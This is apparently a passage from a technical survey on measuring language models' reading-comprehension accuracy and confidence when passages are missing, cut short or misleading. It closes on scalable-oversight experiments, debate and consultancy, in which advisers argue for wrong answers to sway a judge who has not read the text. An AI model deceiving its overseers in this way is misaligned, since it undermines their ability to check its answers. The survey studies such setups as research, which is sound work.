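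Giving the model only the options makes no sense for BoolQ or PubMedQA, because the options are the same for every question in each dataset. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, left PubMedQA out of a similar test for this reason.

The 25% floor also assumes that the model always picks an option. Bandarkar and colleagues note that the floor does not hold for models whose written answers must match the expected form exactly. Probability scoring always produces a choice, but the evaluator should check the option mass again in each control run, because a chat model asked about a missing passage may be about to write that there is no passage.

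### Scores on reading tests without the passage

Liusie and colleagues trained one version of their system with passages and another without them. They used three datasets with four options per question: RACE++, the enlarged set of English exam questions; COSMOS QA, which tests commonsense reading; and ReClor, which tests logical reasoning at graduate level.

| Dataset | With passage | Without passage | Without passage, trained only on RACE++ |
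|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 85.0% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| COSMOS QA | 84.5% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| ReClor | 69.8% | 51.8% | 34.8% |

The last column shows that some of the skill at answering without the passage carries over to questions from another source. A system trained only on English exams correctly answered more than half of the COSMOS QA questions without their passages. Training on COSMOS QA added 14 points, some of which probably came from patterns specific to that dataset.

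*STARC* (2020) found that the model RoBERTa answered 47.1% of RACE questions correctly without the passage, and 40.0% with neither the passage nor the question. About two-thirds of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the options alone. People scored 39.3% without the passage. The same study introduced OneStopQA, a dataset with more carefully designed wrong options. Without the passage, RoBERTa scored 37.2% on it and people scored 31.9%. Better options evidently reduce the problem, though in this case they did not remove it.

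These systems were trained on questions without the passage, so their scores show how much a model can learn to extract from the questions and options. A general-purpose model has had no such training but may have far more background knowledge. *No Mean Feat* (2025) reports question-answering scores for four sizes of Qwen3 with and without the text. From the smallest model to the largest, the score without the text rose from 7.9 to 20.3, while the score with it rose from 81.6 to 86.5. An evaluator therefore needs to repeat the control runs for every model, because a baseline from a weaker model will be too low.

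Larger models' greater knowledge also makes a common summary figure harder to interpret. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) calls accuracy without the text "guessability", accuracy with it "answerability", and the difference "text informativity". For Qwen3, the difference shrank from 74 points to 66 as model size increased, even though the larger models did better with the text. A smaller difference can mean that a model needs the text less, so reports should give both accuracies alongside the difference.

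Bandarkar and colleagues screened Belebele for questions that a crude method could solve without the passage. They compared the words in the passage, question and options, and dropped about 20% of the questions in the final round. A simple model that only registered which words were present then scored 28%. This is good evidence that the wording doesn't give away the answers, but such a model has no general knowledge. One Belebele question asks what an insect gains from being able to fold back its wings, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. A language model that knows about insects could well choose "hiding spaces" without reading the passage. Bandarkar and colleagues avoided yes/no questions partly because existing knowledge can make them easier to answer, so the no-passage control is especially worth running on BoolQ.

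Some benchmark developers now use language models to find and remove questions that can be answered without the passage. For *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long texts, three models tried all 1,604 questions without the texts and could abstain when unsure. The developers removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. On a four-option test that forces an answer, the same rule would discard many sound questions, because three models guessing independently would produce at least two right answers on about 16% of questions.

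### How many options are left, and what the passage adds

Accuracy describes the whole test. To find the individual questions that a model can answer without the passage, Liusie and colleagues use the entropy of the option probabilities, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

*H* = −(*q*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *q*<sub>2</sub> + … + *q<sub>k</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *q<sub>k</sub>*)

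This entropy is measured in bits. The effective number of options is 2 to the power *H*, which ranges from 1, when the model is certain, to *k*, when all *k* options are equally probable. The information the passage adds is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for one question:

| | Option probabilities | Entropy | Effective number of options |
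|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.357 bits | 2.56 |
| With the passage | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.242 bits | 1.18 |

The passage adds 1.357 − 0.242 = 1.115 bits. The most it could add to a four-option question is 2 bits, by taking the model from an even split to certainty. Without the passage, the model was already about a third of the way from an even split to certainty.

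Liusie and colleagues checked both measures with three graduate students. Without the passages, the students correctly answered 91.7% of the 100 questions with the lowest passage-free entropy and 31.7% of the 100 with the highest. Receiving the passage raised their accuracy by 69.3 percentage points on the 50 questions where it added the most information for the model, and by 24.7 points on the 50 where it added the least. The model's probabilities could therefore be used to find questions that people could also answer without reading the passage. For example, one RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister and includes "David" among the options, which people can rule out without the passage.

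The effective number of options does not show how confident the model is in its answer. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 has exactly 2 effective options. It has eliminated two options but has no preference between the others. A model that assigns 0.81 to one option and 0.063 to each of the other three also has very nearly 2 effective options, even though it clearly favours one answer.

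Entropy also does not depend on which option is most probable. If adding the passage changed a model's probabilities from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, the formula would give zero added information, even though the most probable option had changed. An evaluator should therefore also record whether this happens.

Some questions had negative values, which Liusie and colleagues attribute to imperfect models. A perfect model could also produce negative values, because a passage can cast doubt on an answer that general knowledge strongly suggests. The value is guaranteed not to be negative only when averaged over all possible passages. Liusie and colleagues found that the passage-free system was often wrong on the questions with negative values, because the passage contradicted what is usually true.

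Both measures depend on calibration. Squaring the option probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 reduces the effective number of options from 2.56 to 1.33 without changing their ranking. An overconfident model will therefore seem to need the passage less than it does.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (Wang, Gales and Raina, 2024) applies similar mathematics to whole datasets and finds that the passage has less influence, relative to the question, on harder datasets. It measures the passage's influence by averaging the answers over each passage's questions and comparing those averages across passages, so a low value does not mean that a model could answer without the passage.

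### Answering from the options alone

The most detailed work on options-only runs uses tests of knowledge and common sense, which have no passages. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open-weight models a few solved examples and only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Llama 2 70B chose the right ending for 58.5% of HellaSwag items without seeing the text to be continued.

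They tested three explanations:

- **Memory of the test.** They showed the question but removed everything that distinguished the options, for example by replacing all four with the right answer. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then do well. The models barely beat the baseline, and in only one case. This makes exact memorisation unlikely but would miss a model that had learned the items with their options in another order.
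- **Preferences for single options.** They asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models were probably comparing them.
- **Inferring the question.** They asked each model to write the missing question and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as answering directly from the options. They examined 43 ARC items for which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and chosen the right option, and 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

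More recent models are better at inferring the question from the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level test. All scored well above guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering significantly improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, but longer reasoning hardly helped.

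The researchers then read 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC items by three of the models. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to infer the question. The inferred question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer and 9% when it chose a wrong answer. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers ran three checks. The reasoning passed, but they still treat it only as "soft evidence".

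A model could also reconstruct a hidden question from memory. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study of medical tests, the best models reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions from the options. Models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Memorisation would produce this gap, but so could distinctive options, by making a question easier both to reconstruct and to answer. For every model, the largest group of questions was the one it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

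### What success without the passage shows

Researchers have often taken a model's success on incomplete items as a sign that the test is flawed and that the model exploits the flaw. The 2024 study recommends reporting options-only accuracy as a tougher baseline than guessing, but warns against dismissing every success as a trick. The 2025 study argues that options-only accuracy cannot by itself show that a test or a model is flawed, because a model that infers the missing question and answers it is using much the same knowledge the test was meant to measure.

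*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models solve it from the options alone and infer a question that differs from the original. On TruthfulQA, models solved 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. Removing such questions from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged. The figures are approximate because the language model that compared the inferred and original questions agreed with human judgements 82% of the time.

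This defence is convincing for a knowledge test but much weaker for a reading test, because a model that correctly infers the question still hasn't read the passage. If it then chooses the right answer, it must have relied on knowledge, elimination, memory or luck, so the question hasn't tested reading, even if the model's reasoning was impressive.

A model that can answer without the passage may still use the passage when it has one, just as a person who already knows how insects use their wings may still read the paragraph carefully. Srikanth and Rudinger, cited in the 2025 study, reached this conclusion about models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A direct test is to edit the passage so that another option becomes right. If the edited passage says the captain "sailed at once" when the fog cleared at noon, a model that uses the passage should change its answer from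 "At two" to "At noon".

### Confidence without the passage

When the question and its four options carry some information, a model tested without the passage can give an option more than 0.25 without being overconfident. If it can rule out one option and has no basis for choosing among the rest, it should give them 0.33 each. If general knowledge makes an answer right 70% of the time, the model should give that answer 0.7.

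An even split would still be calibrated, because each option in a four-option test is right a quarter of the time on average. But it would discard the model's information about which options are more likely to be right. On questions where the options have a 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 chance of being right, assigning those probabilities gives an average Brier score of 0.48, summed over the four options, while assigning 0.25 to each gives a worse score of 0.75.

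Passage-free confidence should be compared with passage-free accuracy. Liusie and colleagues' passage-free system was right 57.3% of the time on RACE++, and its average confidence was about 5 percentage points higher, the same small excess as with the passage. After they corrected for this excess, the system's accuracy fell steadily as the effective number of options rose, so its confidence was mostly justified. On a set of questions like the ferry item, where a model can rule out one option but can only guess among the other three, accuracy would be about 33%, and a typical confidence of 0.7 would be far too high.

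Whether to keep this prior knowledge in the score depends on the purpose of the test. Subtraction, described under full-text scoring, can remove it if the neutral prompt includes the question and omits only the passage. *Listen-to-Reason* (2026) instead adds a tenth of each option's log-probability without the passage to its score with the passage, because the aim there is to answer correctly, whether from the passage or from prior knowledge.

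A model that has memorised test items may also answer them confidently and correctly without the passage, which makes its confidence look justified. Running the same passage-free control on newly written questions would show how much of that confidence came from knowledge the model can apply to other questions.

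## Answering from part of the passage

Models are often given only part of the passage when they answer reading questions. A model might see the end of a long article, or three excerpts that a search tool picked out. The missing text may contain the answer or may be irrelevant, so the right level of confidence depends on what the text it does have says. Testing a model only with the whole passage and with no passage doesn't show whether its confidence adjusts in this way.

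### How passages lose text

A model commonly sees only part of a passage because every language model has a maximum number of tokens it can accept, and software shortens any prompt that exceeds it. Retrieval systems search a large collection and pass on only the excerpts that look most relevant to the question. Sometimes the model gets a summary instead of the passage, like the 32-word notes in Guo and colleagues' forecasting experiment, or a debate transcript that includes only what the debaters chose to quote from it. Researchers also remove text deliberately to see how a model responds.

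When scoring an option, EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness joins the prompt and the option into one sequence of tokens and, if the sequence is too long for the model, cuts tokens from the start. Ryan (2025) explains in a blog post on the software that this keeps the final tokens, which are the ones the model has to predict. Huawei's (2024) script for running the harness also cuts the prompt from the start.

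When software shortens a long prompt by cutting from the start, it removes any instructions and worked examples first, then the opening of the passage. The question and options usually come last in a reading test, so they remain. The software still returns a log-probability for every option, and readers can't tell from those numbers that the model never received the start of the passage.

With full-text scoring, the amount cut from the prompt also depends on the length of the option. Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens and the prompt has 2,100. The software drops the first 54 tokens of the prompt when it scores a three-token option, and the first 63 when it scores a twelve-token option. The model therefore scores the two options using slightly different text.

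The harness has a separate rolling mode for measuring how well a model predicts a long text, such as a whole book chapter in Ryan's example. It moves a window along the text and adds up the log-probabilities from all the windows. This mode would not solve the problem here, because a window that contains the question still leaves out the start of a long passage.

The passages in RACE, BoolQ, Belebele and PubMedQA are short enough to fit whole in the context windows of most current models. The context limit matters more for long-passage datasets such as QuALITY, for small or old models, and for prompts with several worked examples. An evaluator should count the tokens in every prompt before the run and report separately on the items that exceed the limit.

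### The probability to aim for

When a model sees only part of a passage, its confidence should match

*P*(the chosen option is right | the question, the options and the text shown)

If the ferry passage breaks off after "fog closed the harbour until noon", the remaining text points to "At noon", although the full passage makes "At two" the right answer. A model that gives "At noon" a probability of 0.6 picks the wrong answer, but the 0.6 is justified if, over many passages cut short like this one, the answers it gives 0.6 are right about 60% of the time. A model that gave "At noon" 0.95 would be answering as if the fragment were the whole passage.

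In an invented test, each question comes with half of its passage, and that half contains the sentence that decides the answer for 50% of the questions. When the model has that sentence, it is right 95% of the time. Without it, the model can rule out one of the four options and has to guess among the other three, so it is right a third of the time. (It might do better without the sentence on real datasets, where many questions can be answered without comprehension, as Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) note in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*.) Its overall accuracy on the invented test is 0.64. The table compares three ways of stating confidence in the same answers.

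| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.26 | 0.297 | 0.5 |
| 0.64 every time | 0 | 0.230 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 with the deciding sentence, 0.33 without it | 0 | 0.135 | 0.84 |

A model that always assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 behaves almost as if it had the whole passage. Assigning 0.64 every time is calibrated on average, but no constant probability can distinguish answers the text supports from guesses.

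The confidences in the last row would also be more reliable on a different test. If the deciding sentence were present in 80% of cases, accuracy would rise to 0.83, and a constant confidence of 0.64 would be too low. Stating 0.95 when the sentence is present and 0.33 when it is missing would still be calibrated, because those figures don't depend on how often it is missing.

To do this, the model has to detect from the text alone whether the deciding sentence is there. The ferry fragment gives a good clue, since it never mentions a Tuesday departure. Other fragments give no clue. If the missing part corrects an earlier statement, the remaining text can look complete and support the wrong option.

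### Truncated Wikipedia paragraphs

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, cut short the paragraphs for 400 SQuAD questions to measure how confidence responds to lost text. The idea comes from multiple imputation, in which a statistician fills gaps in data several times with plausible values and uses the differences between the completed datasets to estimate how much uncertainty the gaps cause. Van Buuren treats each answer sampled from a language model as one way of filling in the missing text, so the answers should vary more as more text disappears.

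GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times at each of five levels of text, from none to the whole paragraph. The intermediate levels kept the beginning of the paragraph, whereas the Evaluation Harness keeps the end. Van Buuren defined confidence as the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one, and also calculated their entropy.

On the 148 questions where the paragraph clearly made a difference, accuracy fell to 0.05 as the text was removed, but confidence was still 0.52. About half of the ten answers agreed with one another, although almost none were right. Entropy rose steadily and followed the loss of accuracy more closely than confidence did.

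The choice of questions favours entropy, as van Buuren acknowledges. Each of the 148 questions had to have an entropy of at least 0.5 (using natural logarithms) when the model answered without the paragraph. If the model gives one answer eight times out of ten and another answer twice, the entropy is just over 0.5, while a nine-to-one split gives 0.33. The selection therefore left out the questions on which the model was most consistently wrong.

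Across all 400 questions, entropy had a smaller advantage over confidence. With half the paragraph shown, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for confidence. Entropy also explained more of the variation at the other intermediate levels, but neither measure came close to identifying the right answers.

Neither measure can detect an error that the model makes consistently. With the paragraph, the model correctly answered that "AFC" stood for American Football Conference. Without it, nearly every answer was "Asian Football Confederation", so confidence was high and entropy was close to zero. Van Buuren counted 41 such questions. Without the paragraph, the model consistently answered another 54 questions correctly, and its answers to 175 others varied.

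These results come from repeated sampling, not token probabilities. When a model writes its own answers, ten samples can scatter over many wrong answers, which raises entropy a lot. A test with four fixed options leaves less room for confidence and entropy to differ, and with two options, as in BoolQ, either one determines the other. The 0.52 is therefore a reason to test option probabilities on shortened passages, but it does not predict the result.

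Van Buuren suggests that the softmax function may cause the overconfidence by concentrating probability on the most likely response. If the probabilities are too concentrated, the scores that the model has learned to produce are a more likely cause, because softmax gives an even split whenever the scores it receives are equal.

### Option probabilities on shortened video

The most direct evidence on option probabilities comes from video. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 five-option questions about short clips. Ortiz normally gave the model up to 18 still frames from a clip, but in other runs gave it six, taken from the whole clip, the first half or the second half. Ortiz asked for a single letter and rescaled the probabilities of the five option letters, which were consistently among the 20 probabilities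 the interface returned.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average confidence | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole clip | 82.4% | 87.1% | 4.7 points |
| 6, whole clip | 81.3% | 87.6% | 6.3 points |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 86.1% | 8.8 points |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 87.2% | 8.5 points |

In a separate run, the model reported its confidence as a number. On matched questions, this reported confidence fell from 0.832 with 18 frames to 0.804 with six, while the option probability rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz contrasts these small changes with the 67% cut in frames and concludes that the model's confidence does not track the available evidence.

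The number of frames is the wrong measure, though, because six are often enough to understand a short clip, as Ortiz acknowledges. Accuracy in the letter run fell by only about one point. A calibrated model's confidence should have fallen by about the same amount, so the option probabilities were off by less than two points.

Self-reported confidence did better than Ortiz's conclusion suggests. Accuracy in that run fell 3.8 points, from 76.4% to 72.6%, and average confidence fell by a similar amount, about 3 points. Among answers with a self-reported confidence of at least 0.71, the error rate was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with six, while the share of questions that passed this threshold fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. When evidence is lost, fewer answers should pass the threshold, but about the same share of them should be right.

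The half-clip runs are better evidence of a problem with option probabilities. Accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points, while average confidence fell by no more than 1 point. But with 300 questions, part of that difference could be due to chance. In the self-report run, the half clips gave slightly higher accuracy than six frames from the whole clip, which reverses the order in the table.

### Training confidence on varying evidence

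Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call the evidence a model has at a given moment its evidence state. They set two criteria for confidence across such states:

1. Calibration in the usual sense, measured over all the states together.
2. Evidence sensitivity: when the evidence for a question changes, confidence changes by as much as the success rate.

If *s* and *t* are two states of the same question, *c* is the confidence and *p* the success rate, evidence sensitivity requires

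*c<sub>t</sub>* − *c<sub>s</sub>* ≈ *p<sub>t</sub>* − *p<sub>s</sub>*

Li and colleagues prove that the average squared error of a confidence measure splits into two parts. One is the error in each question's average confidence, and the other is the error in how confidence changes between states. Suppose every question in the half-passage example appears once with its deciding sentence and once without. The errors are then:

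| Stated confidence | Error in the average | Error in the changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.162 |
| 0.64 every time | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.95 with the deciding sentence, 0.33 without it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each total is 0.135 less than the Brier score given earlier, which also includes the error that remains when every stated probability is correct, since some answers will still be wrong. Lowering a constant confidence from 0.9 to 0.64 removes the error in the average but none of the error in the changes between the two versions of the question. No other constant can do better, because it would also give both versions the same number.

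Li and colleagues' method, SuffiCE, trains a model to estimate its own success rate. They first have the model answer each question ten times from each evidence state and record the share of right answers. In a second prompt, they show the model the question and the evidence, and ask it to reply A if it has enough information to answer or S if it should seek more. The rescaled probability of A is the model's confidence, and training moves it towards the recorded success rate.

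The model gives this probability before answering, and it concerns the evidence rather than an answer option. The prompt also quotes one question to ask another, an arrangement that led to misplaced scores in Guo and colleagues' forecasting experiment. Anyone who copies the prompt should check the option mass.

Li and colleagues tested four models on three datasets. In MIMIC, the model uses parts of a patient's record to choose among four abdominal diseases. In MedQA, it names a diagnosis in its own words, and in MuSiQue, it answers a question that requires facts from three paragraphs. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B. The "change correlation" measures how closely changes in confidence follow changes in the success rate.

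| Dataset | Brier score: untrained | Trained | AUROC: untrained | Trained | Change correlation: untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.080 | 0.788 | 0.857 | 0.353 | 0.447 |
| MedQA | 0.143 | 0.091 | 0.744 | 0.826 | 0.413 | 0.489 |
| MuSiQue | 0.182 | 0.092 | 0.738 | 0.830 | 0.274 | 0.717 |

Across all models and datasets, training lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised AUROC by as much as 0.16. These Brier scores compare confidence with the success rate over ten answers rather than with a single right or wrong answer, so they are lower than ordinary Brier scores and can't be compared with them.

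Untrained models are overconfident when they have only part of the evidence, most clearly on MuSiQue. One question asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The first paragraph establishes that the religion is Islam, the second that the convert was Ali, and the third that Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari. On questions of this type, a model given only the first two of the needed paragraphs was right 6% of the time, but its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 after. Whenever the model was given any paragraphs, it was given three, with related but unhelpful ones filling the gaps, so it couldn't tell from the number of paragraphs whether evidence was missing.

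With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-9B's untrained confidence was too high on all three datasets, while that of Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 was too low on all three. So a model that has only part of the evidence isn't necessarily overconfident.

Training on complete evidence alone was less effective than training on varied evidence. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B both ways for the same number of steps, and its Brier score on MuSiQue was 0.101 with complete evidence and 0.078 with varied evidence. A model trained only on complete evidence can learn which questions are hard, but it gets no practice at noticing when evidence is missing.

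The improvement also depended on the dataset. Training Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA and testing it on MIMIC raised AUROC from 0.689 to 0.746, but the Brier score got worse, from 0.124 to 0.167. The model got better at ranking evidence states by how likely it was to answer correctly, but its probabilities became less accurate. A hospital or test developer would therefore need to check the trained confidence on questions with known answers from its own material before treating it as a success rate.

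Even on its own dataset, the trained estimate can be far from the model's actual success rate on a single case. Given only the history of a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder, in one MedQA case, Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in two of ten answers. Its confidence was 0.96 before training and 0.50 after. Adding the biopsy and X-ray results raised its success rate to 100% and its trained confidence to 0.97.

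### Testing option probabilities on a shortened passage

None of these three studies measured option probabilities on a written passage with text removed. Van Buuren used repeated answers, Ortiz used video, and Li and colleagues used the probability of choosing to answer. An evaluator who wants to rely on option probabilities in this situation can test them by running the same questions in four forms:

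| Text shown | What should happen to accuracy and confidence |
|---|---|
| Whole passage | Starting point for the comparison |
| Passage without the deciding sentence | Both fall by about the same amount |
| Passage without another sentence of similar length | Neither changes much |
| No passage | Both fall to the level that the question and options support |

Removing an irrelevant sentence shows whether the model's confidence falls because the answer is missing or merely because the text is shorter or less fluent. If confidence falls equally whichever sentence is removed, the drop is due to the change in the text's length or fluency rather than the loss of the answer.

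Someone has to identify the deciding sentence, and some questions have more than one. In the ferry passage, removing only "sailed at two" leaves the remark that the captain waited for the tide, which is still evidence against the option "At noon". If removing the deciding sentence hardly lowers accuracy, the remaining text may still reveal the answer, or the model may not have needed the passage. The evaluator should find out which explanation applies before judging the model's confidence.

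Comparing results question by question is most informative, because averages can hide changes that cancel out. For example, a model might become less confident on questions it can still answer and more confident on questions it can't. The evaluator should also remeasure the option mass in each form, as in the passage-free runs.

### When the text cannot settle the question

When evidence is missing, a system can lower its confidence in an answer or mark the question as unanswerable. Early versions of SQuAD gave systems no reason to do the second, since every question had an answer in its paragraph and a system could pick the most plausible span. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, and gave credit for leaving them unanswered.

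Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, extended the idea to retrieved text. They call a context sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

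The definition doesn't require the answer to be true or anyone to know the right answer in advance, so a system can apply it while in use. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

They used these labels to test how much a length limit matters, keeping the first 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens of the retrieved text on three question-answering datasets. The share of questions with sufficient context rose modestly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and hardly at all after that. This suggests that cutting retrieved text at 6,000 tokens does little harm on those datasets, but in a single long passage the deciding sentence may be anywhere.

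Even with insufficient context, the best models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Joren and colleagues think prior knowledge explains most of these cases. In others, the text supplied a fact that the model lacked, or the question had only a few possible answers. Every multiple-choice question limits the possible answers, so accuracy without sufficient text should be even higher on a multiple-choice test. The label "insufficient" therefore does not mean that confidence should be low. In the half-passage example, the label would apply to questions that the model gets right a third of the time. When general knowledge can settle a question despite insufficient text, the model might be right nearly always.

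The models often gave a wrong answer when they could have declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. But some of the drop is appropriate, because the added text answered many of the questions. The wrong answers that models gave with insufficient context are stronger evidence of overconfidence.

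### Missing and misleading passages

Small models can be good at declining to answer when the prompt explicitly offers that choice. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the Natural Questions and HotpotQA datasets. Each question came with five passages, and the model had to choose between "answer" and "abstain". In the "missing" condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The table shows how often the models answered when told to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

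| Model | Natural Questions: missing | Misleading | HotpotQA: missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0% | 43.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

The models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the time on average when it was misleading. Asking them to reason first about whether the text was sufficient lowered that rate only to 37.8%. Under these two instructions, 63% of the answers to misleading passages repeated the planted name.

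Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. That is reasonable for a system that people use to find facts, but in a reading test the passage determines the right answer. If the edited passage names Anne Archer as the singer, a model that answers "Anne Archer" has read it correctly. The check with the edited ferry passage in the previous section relies on this behaviour to show whether a model uses the text. Joren and colleagues' definition also allows a passage to be sufficient even if it is wrong.

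High confidence in the answer a misleading passage supports is therefore calibrated if the answer key follows the passage, and overconfident if the key follows the facts. An evaluator has to choose the key before measuring calibration. The distinction is easy to miss with retrieved text, because the excerpts serve as both the reading passage and evidence about the world.

Setiawan also tried having the models abstain when their answer conflicted with the one they gave from memory, without any passages. This reduced the share of questions with misleading passages that they answered to 13.3%. But when all five passages supported the right answer, it also reduced the share they answered from 79.3% to 33.4%. In a reading test, a check like this would penalise a model for learning something new from the passage.

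### Adding a "cannot be determined" option

Ordinary option probabilities have to sum to 1 over the listed answers, even when the text supports none of them. Adding an option such as "Cannot be determined from the text" gives the model somewhere else to put that probability. These invented figures are for the ferry passage cut off at noon:

| Option | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| At nine | 0.08 | 0.04 |
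| At noon | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| At two | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| It did not leave | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Cannot be determined | not offered | 0.50 |

Both columns rank the four original answers in the same order. If the evaluator removes the fifth option and rescales the rest, "At noon" returns to 0.62 and the scores no longer show the model's doubt about the text. The 0.62 estimates how likely "At noon" is to be right if the model has to choose an answer, and the 0.50 estimates how likely the text is to leave the question open.

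The answer key has to change as well. In the half-passage example, suppose a model picks "Cannot be determined" whenever the deciding sentence is missing and is still 95% accurate when the sentence is there. Its accuracy is 47.5% under the original key, which counts only the full-passage answer as correct, and 97.5% under a key that counts "Cannot be determined" as correct whenever the sentence is missing. The revised key no longer penalises the model for not guessing, but it also no longer measures how good the model's guesses are.

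A dedicated option is not always the best way to detect unanswerable questions. In *Answer Uncertainty and Unanswerability in Multiple-Choice Machine Reading Comprehension*, Raina and Gales (2022) made four copies of each question in RACE and ReClor and replaced a different option with "none of the above" in each, so that it was correct in a quarter of the copies. They trained one system on all the copies and another only on questions that still had their right answer. With the second system, they used the entropy of the option probabilities, averaged over several models, to detect questions without a right answer.

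On ReClor, entropy detected the unanswerable questions better than the system trained to choose "none of the above". Raina and Gales make this claim only for ReClor, a difficult dataset that has 4,638 original training questions, compared with 87,866 in RACE. Later in 2022, in *Multiple-Choice Question Generation*, they used the same entropy measure to assess whether machine-written questions were answerable.

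High entropy can occur because the text lacks the answer, the right option is missing from the list, or the question is hard for the model. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a fragment like the ferry passage cut off at noon can lead the model to put most of its probability on a wrong option.

"None of the above" and "cannot be determined" also mean different things. If the full ferry passage came with only the options "At nine", "At noon" and "It did not leave", the right response would be "none of the above", because the passage gives an answer that is not on the list. If the passage broke off at noon, the right response would be "cannot be determined". Raina and Gales removed options and left the passages whole, so their results apply more directly to flawed questions than to missing text.

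An evaluator who adds a "cannot be determined" option should include it in every run, even when the model sees the whole passage and the option is wrong. Otherwise its presence would reveal that text is missing. Its letter should also vary, because if it always came last, a model that favours the last letter could appear to recognise that it lacks information. Letter scoring works better here than full-text scoring, which would compare the probability of a long stock phrase with that of short answers such as "At two".

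## Judges who have not read the passage

When software shortens a passage, it cuts text without regard to which answer is right. In debate experiments, people or models who have read the passage choose which parts a judge sees, and some of them try to make the judge pick a wrong answer. The judge's confidence in an answer should still match how often such answers are right, given the text shown.

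These experiments belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. To test a method of supervision, researchers need questions that they know the answers to but the supervisor can't answer alone. A reading test easily provides such questions, because researchers can hide the passage from the judge, so that anyone who has read it knows more than the judge does.

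Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as such a method in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer assigned at random. With two options, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. On the ferry question, an adviser assigned "At noon" could quote only "fog closed the harbour until noon". In a debate, the opponent could reply with "sailed at two".

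### QuALITY and its hard questions

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a dataset of four-option questions that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. The question writers first read a whole document, often a public-domain science fiction story from Project Gutenberg. Other people then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. A question counts as hard if most of the 45-second readers got it wrong. Readers with unlimited time answered 89% of the hard questions correctly.

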